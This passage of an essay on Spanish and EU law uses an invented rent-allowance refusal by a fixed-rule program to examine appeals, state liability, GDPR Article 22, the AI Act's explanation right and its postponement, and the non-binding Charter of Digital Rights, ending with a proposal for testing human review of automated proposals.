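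Such records would help citizens, because Ley 39/2015 presumes that administrative acts are valid, and an applicant must otherwise show what went wrong inside a system she cannot see. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, the authority must prove that it complied, but only with the GDPR's own requirements. These include using accurate data, but not reading a housing decree correctly.

Enforcement is also weak. A company that breaks the GDPR risks a large fine, but Spain's 2018 data protection statute exempts most public bodies from fines. The regulator can declare that a public body broke the law and order it to correct the violation.

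### An invented refusal

In an invented case, Marta applies online to her regional government for a rent allowance. A program checks her household's income against official databases and refuses her application with no employee involved. Her brother moved out last year, but the municipal register still lists him at her address, so his salary puts the household over the income limit.

The region may already have broken the law by deciding so quickly, because Article 82 of Ley 39/2015 requires a public body to let people see the file and comment before it decides. It may skip this step only if it relies solely on what the applicant put forward, and here the program used the register and her brother's salary. Tahirí Moreno lists the main defects that can affect the validity of an algorithmic decision as a missing hearing, missing or inadequate reasons, and using the algorithm in place of the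 law.

The refusal letter must include the appeals open to Marta, where to lodge them and the deadlines. Under Article 41, the region has named its directorate-general for housing as the body responsible if someone appeals, so the directorate answers for the refusal even if another department wrote the program. Marta has one month to appeal to the directorate's superior, the regional housing minister. She needs no lawyer at this stage, and proof of her brother's new address would probably settle the matter. If the directorate's decisions were final within the administration, she could ask it to reconsider or go straight to court.

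Ley 39/2015 does not expressly require a person to read the appeal. But the decision on the appeal must deal with every issue the case raises, and a program that only compares figures cannot consider an argument that the register is out of date.

If the minister rejects the appeal, Marta has two months to go to the administrative courts. If she gets no reply within three months, she may treat the silence as a rejection and go to court. The judge can annul the refusal and, because fixed rules determine who gets the allowance, order the region to pay it. If the grant were discretionary, the judge could not choose the outcome, so the region would decide again, possibly with the same system. Marta would need a lawyer, and the losing side usually pays the costs, which could easily exceed the allowance.

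Winning would help only her. If the register is wrong about other tenants too, Article 109 of Ley 39/2015 lets the region revoke their refusals on its own initiative, but does not require it to look for other errors.

### When the state must pay

The appeal gets Marta her allowance, but it does not compensate her for losses she suffered while waiting. If she fell behind with the rent, lost the flat and had to pay for a move, she could claim under Article 32 of Ley 40/2015, which makes public bodies liable for harm that results from the normal or abnormal working of public services. She would not have to prove that anyone was at fault, which suits automated decisions rather well because the mistake might be a programmer's, a register clerk's or nobody's in particular.

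Marta would have to prove that the refusal caused her loss, and that the loss is real, measurable in money and particular to her. She cannot recover a loss that the law requires her to bear. Annulment of the refusal does not automatically entitle her to compensation, and Spanish courts have often denied it where an authority had acted within a reasonable margin of judgement. A program that compares an income with a limit has no such margin. She has one year to claim from notification of the final ruling that annuls the refusal.

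Her claim is against the region, because the refusal is the region's act even if a company supplied the software. The region can then pursue the supplier under their contract, and it must recover the money from any employee who acted with intent or gross negligence.

Article 34 excludes compensation for harm that nobody could have foreseen or avoided given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This exclusion does not cover harm caused by an old entry in a register. It could matter more in machine learning, where a region might argue that nobody could have predicted why the model would refuse a particular applicant. That argument should fail if ordinary testing would have revealed the problem, and the records that accountability requires would show whether the region had tested the model.

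If a breach of the GDPR, such as the use of inaccurate data, caused the harm, Article 82 also gives a right to compensation, including for non-material harm such as distress. The region avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

### What EU law adds

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right covers decisions made by fixed-rule programs as well as by machine learning. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision. Public bodies will nearly always rely on legal authorisation.

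Citizens have fewer guarantees when a law authorises an automated decision than when the decision is based on a contract or consent. With a contract or consent, the GDPR guarantees them the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not list them. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 requires little beyond naming the responsible bodies. For central government, Royal Decree 203/2021 also requires the resolution authorising an automated action to set out the available appeals and measures to protect people's rights.

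Marta could therefore argue that her region had no valid authorisation unless its own rules contained similar safeguards. The region would reply that Ley 39/2015 already lets her appeal. That reply has some force, but an appeal comes after the refusal and does not guarantee that a person will read it. Article 22 is stricter about health data, which a care allowance would involve. It requires suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

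The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that this entitles them to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that sending them a complex formula is not enough.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation, which applies even when an official takes the final decision. People who believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the body that took it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes benefits systems. But the Act excludes fixed-rule software, so if Marta's program only compares an income with a limit, Article 86 does not entitle her to an explanation.

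The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act formally applies already, but it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for Article 86. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules for benefits systems, including the provision that classifies them as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. Until then, a public body can argue that it has nothing to explain.

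Some people may wait longer, because the Omnibus keeps systems already in service on that date outside the Act until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A region that launches a model in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore delay compliance by more than two and a half years. Tahirí Moreno already considers the right to an explanation ineffective in public administration, and argues that the law needs a specific one.

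### The Charter of Digital Rights

The Spanish government's *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (Charter of Digital Rights, 2021) covers much of what binding law leaves out. It recognises a right to ask for human intervention and to challenge decisions by AI systems that affect a person's life or property. Under the Charter, public bodies should disclose what data a system used in a given procedure, its margin of error and whether its output decides the case. They should give reasons for decisions in plain language, mentioning the technology used and explaining how they applied the criteria. When they design algorithms for automated or partly automated decisions, they should assess the effect on digital rights. People should make discretionary decisions, unless legal rules provide for automation with adequate safeguards.

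The Charter is not binding. By its own terms, it has no regulatory character and offers public authorities a frame of reference. Marta could not have her refusal annulled for breach of the Charter alone, but she could rely on Ley 39/2015 where the two overlap, as they do on the duty to give reasons. In *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, Cotino Hueso prefers to explore what existing rights can do before recognising new ones, because existing rights already come with guarantees, though he accepts that new rights have symbolic and educational value.

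Piñar helped prepare the Charter as a member of the advisory group whose work the government drew on. Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo coordinated the group, five other members acted as rapporteurs, and Piñar was one of twelve further experts. According to a footnote, the members did not necessarily agree on every point and the result does not commit any of them individually, so one cannot attribute a particular clause to him.

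He had already belonged to a group of seven experts on citizens' digital rights, according to *Integrantes del Grupo de Trabajo sobre Derechos Digitales de los Ciudadanos*, a 2017 press note from the Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital. He explained in the lecture that one of the group's tasks was to consider how far the law should recognise new digital rights. The Charter provides for offline alternatives for people who cannot or do not want to use digital means, which resembles his right not to be digital. But this provision excludes anyone whom the law obliges to use digital means, and he had criticised that obligation.

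### Which decisions should people keep?

The Charter's rule on discretionary decisions reflects the argument for a "reserve of humanity". Ponce Solé (2025) quotes the view that good administration includes being "humane and human", by explaining decisions clearly and showing empathy for the people they affect. The argument is strongest where officials have a real choice. An official who may make an exception for a tenant in unusual difficulty can consider circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the criteria, and can answer for the decision. A model trained on old files will tend to repeat past decisions, including bad ones.

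The argument from empathy is much weaker for clear rules. If a decree sets the income limit at €20,000, empathy is no reason to refuse a tenant who earns €19,500 or to accept one who earns €20,500. A fixed-rule program treats both as the decree requires every time, whereas two clerks may decide differently. An error in the program affects many cases, as the Supreme Court noted in the BOSCO case, but one correction fixes it for all future cases.

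Tahirí Moreno (2023), in *El principio de presunción de falibilidad de las decisiones algorítmicas desfavorables*, favours machine learning trained on past cases with known outcomes, but only for rule-bound powers. This limit is cautious but odd, because where the rule is clear, a public body hardly needs a model to infer it from old cases, and a fixed-rule program is easier to check. His more useful proposal is to presume that an unfavourable algorithmic decision may be wrong, which runs against the ordinary presumption that administrative acts are valid. In a case like Marta's, the region might then have to show that its data were right.

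Her case also shows where even a fixed-rule program needs human review. The program applied a clear rule correctly, but to a household that no longer existed. A sensible arrangement would let the program grant allowances by itself and send every proposed refusal to an official.

That would only help if the official did more than confirm the output. In guidelines they revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities count human involvement as meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The overloaded official whom Martín Fernández describes would not meet that standard. The Charter may make matters slightly worse, because it entitles people to an explanation when a decision departs from the system's proposal. This protects someone whom an official treats more harshly than the system proposed, but it also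 gives a busy official a reason to follow the proposal.

A public body can test whether its officials properly review a program's proposals by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch. This would be more informative than the share of proposals they overturn alone, which may be low because the program is accurate or because the officials are inattentive. The results would also give the body evidence to present under Article 24.
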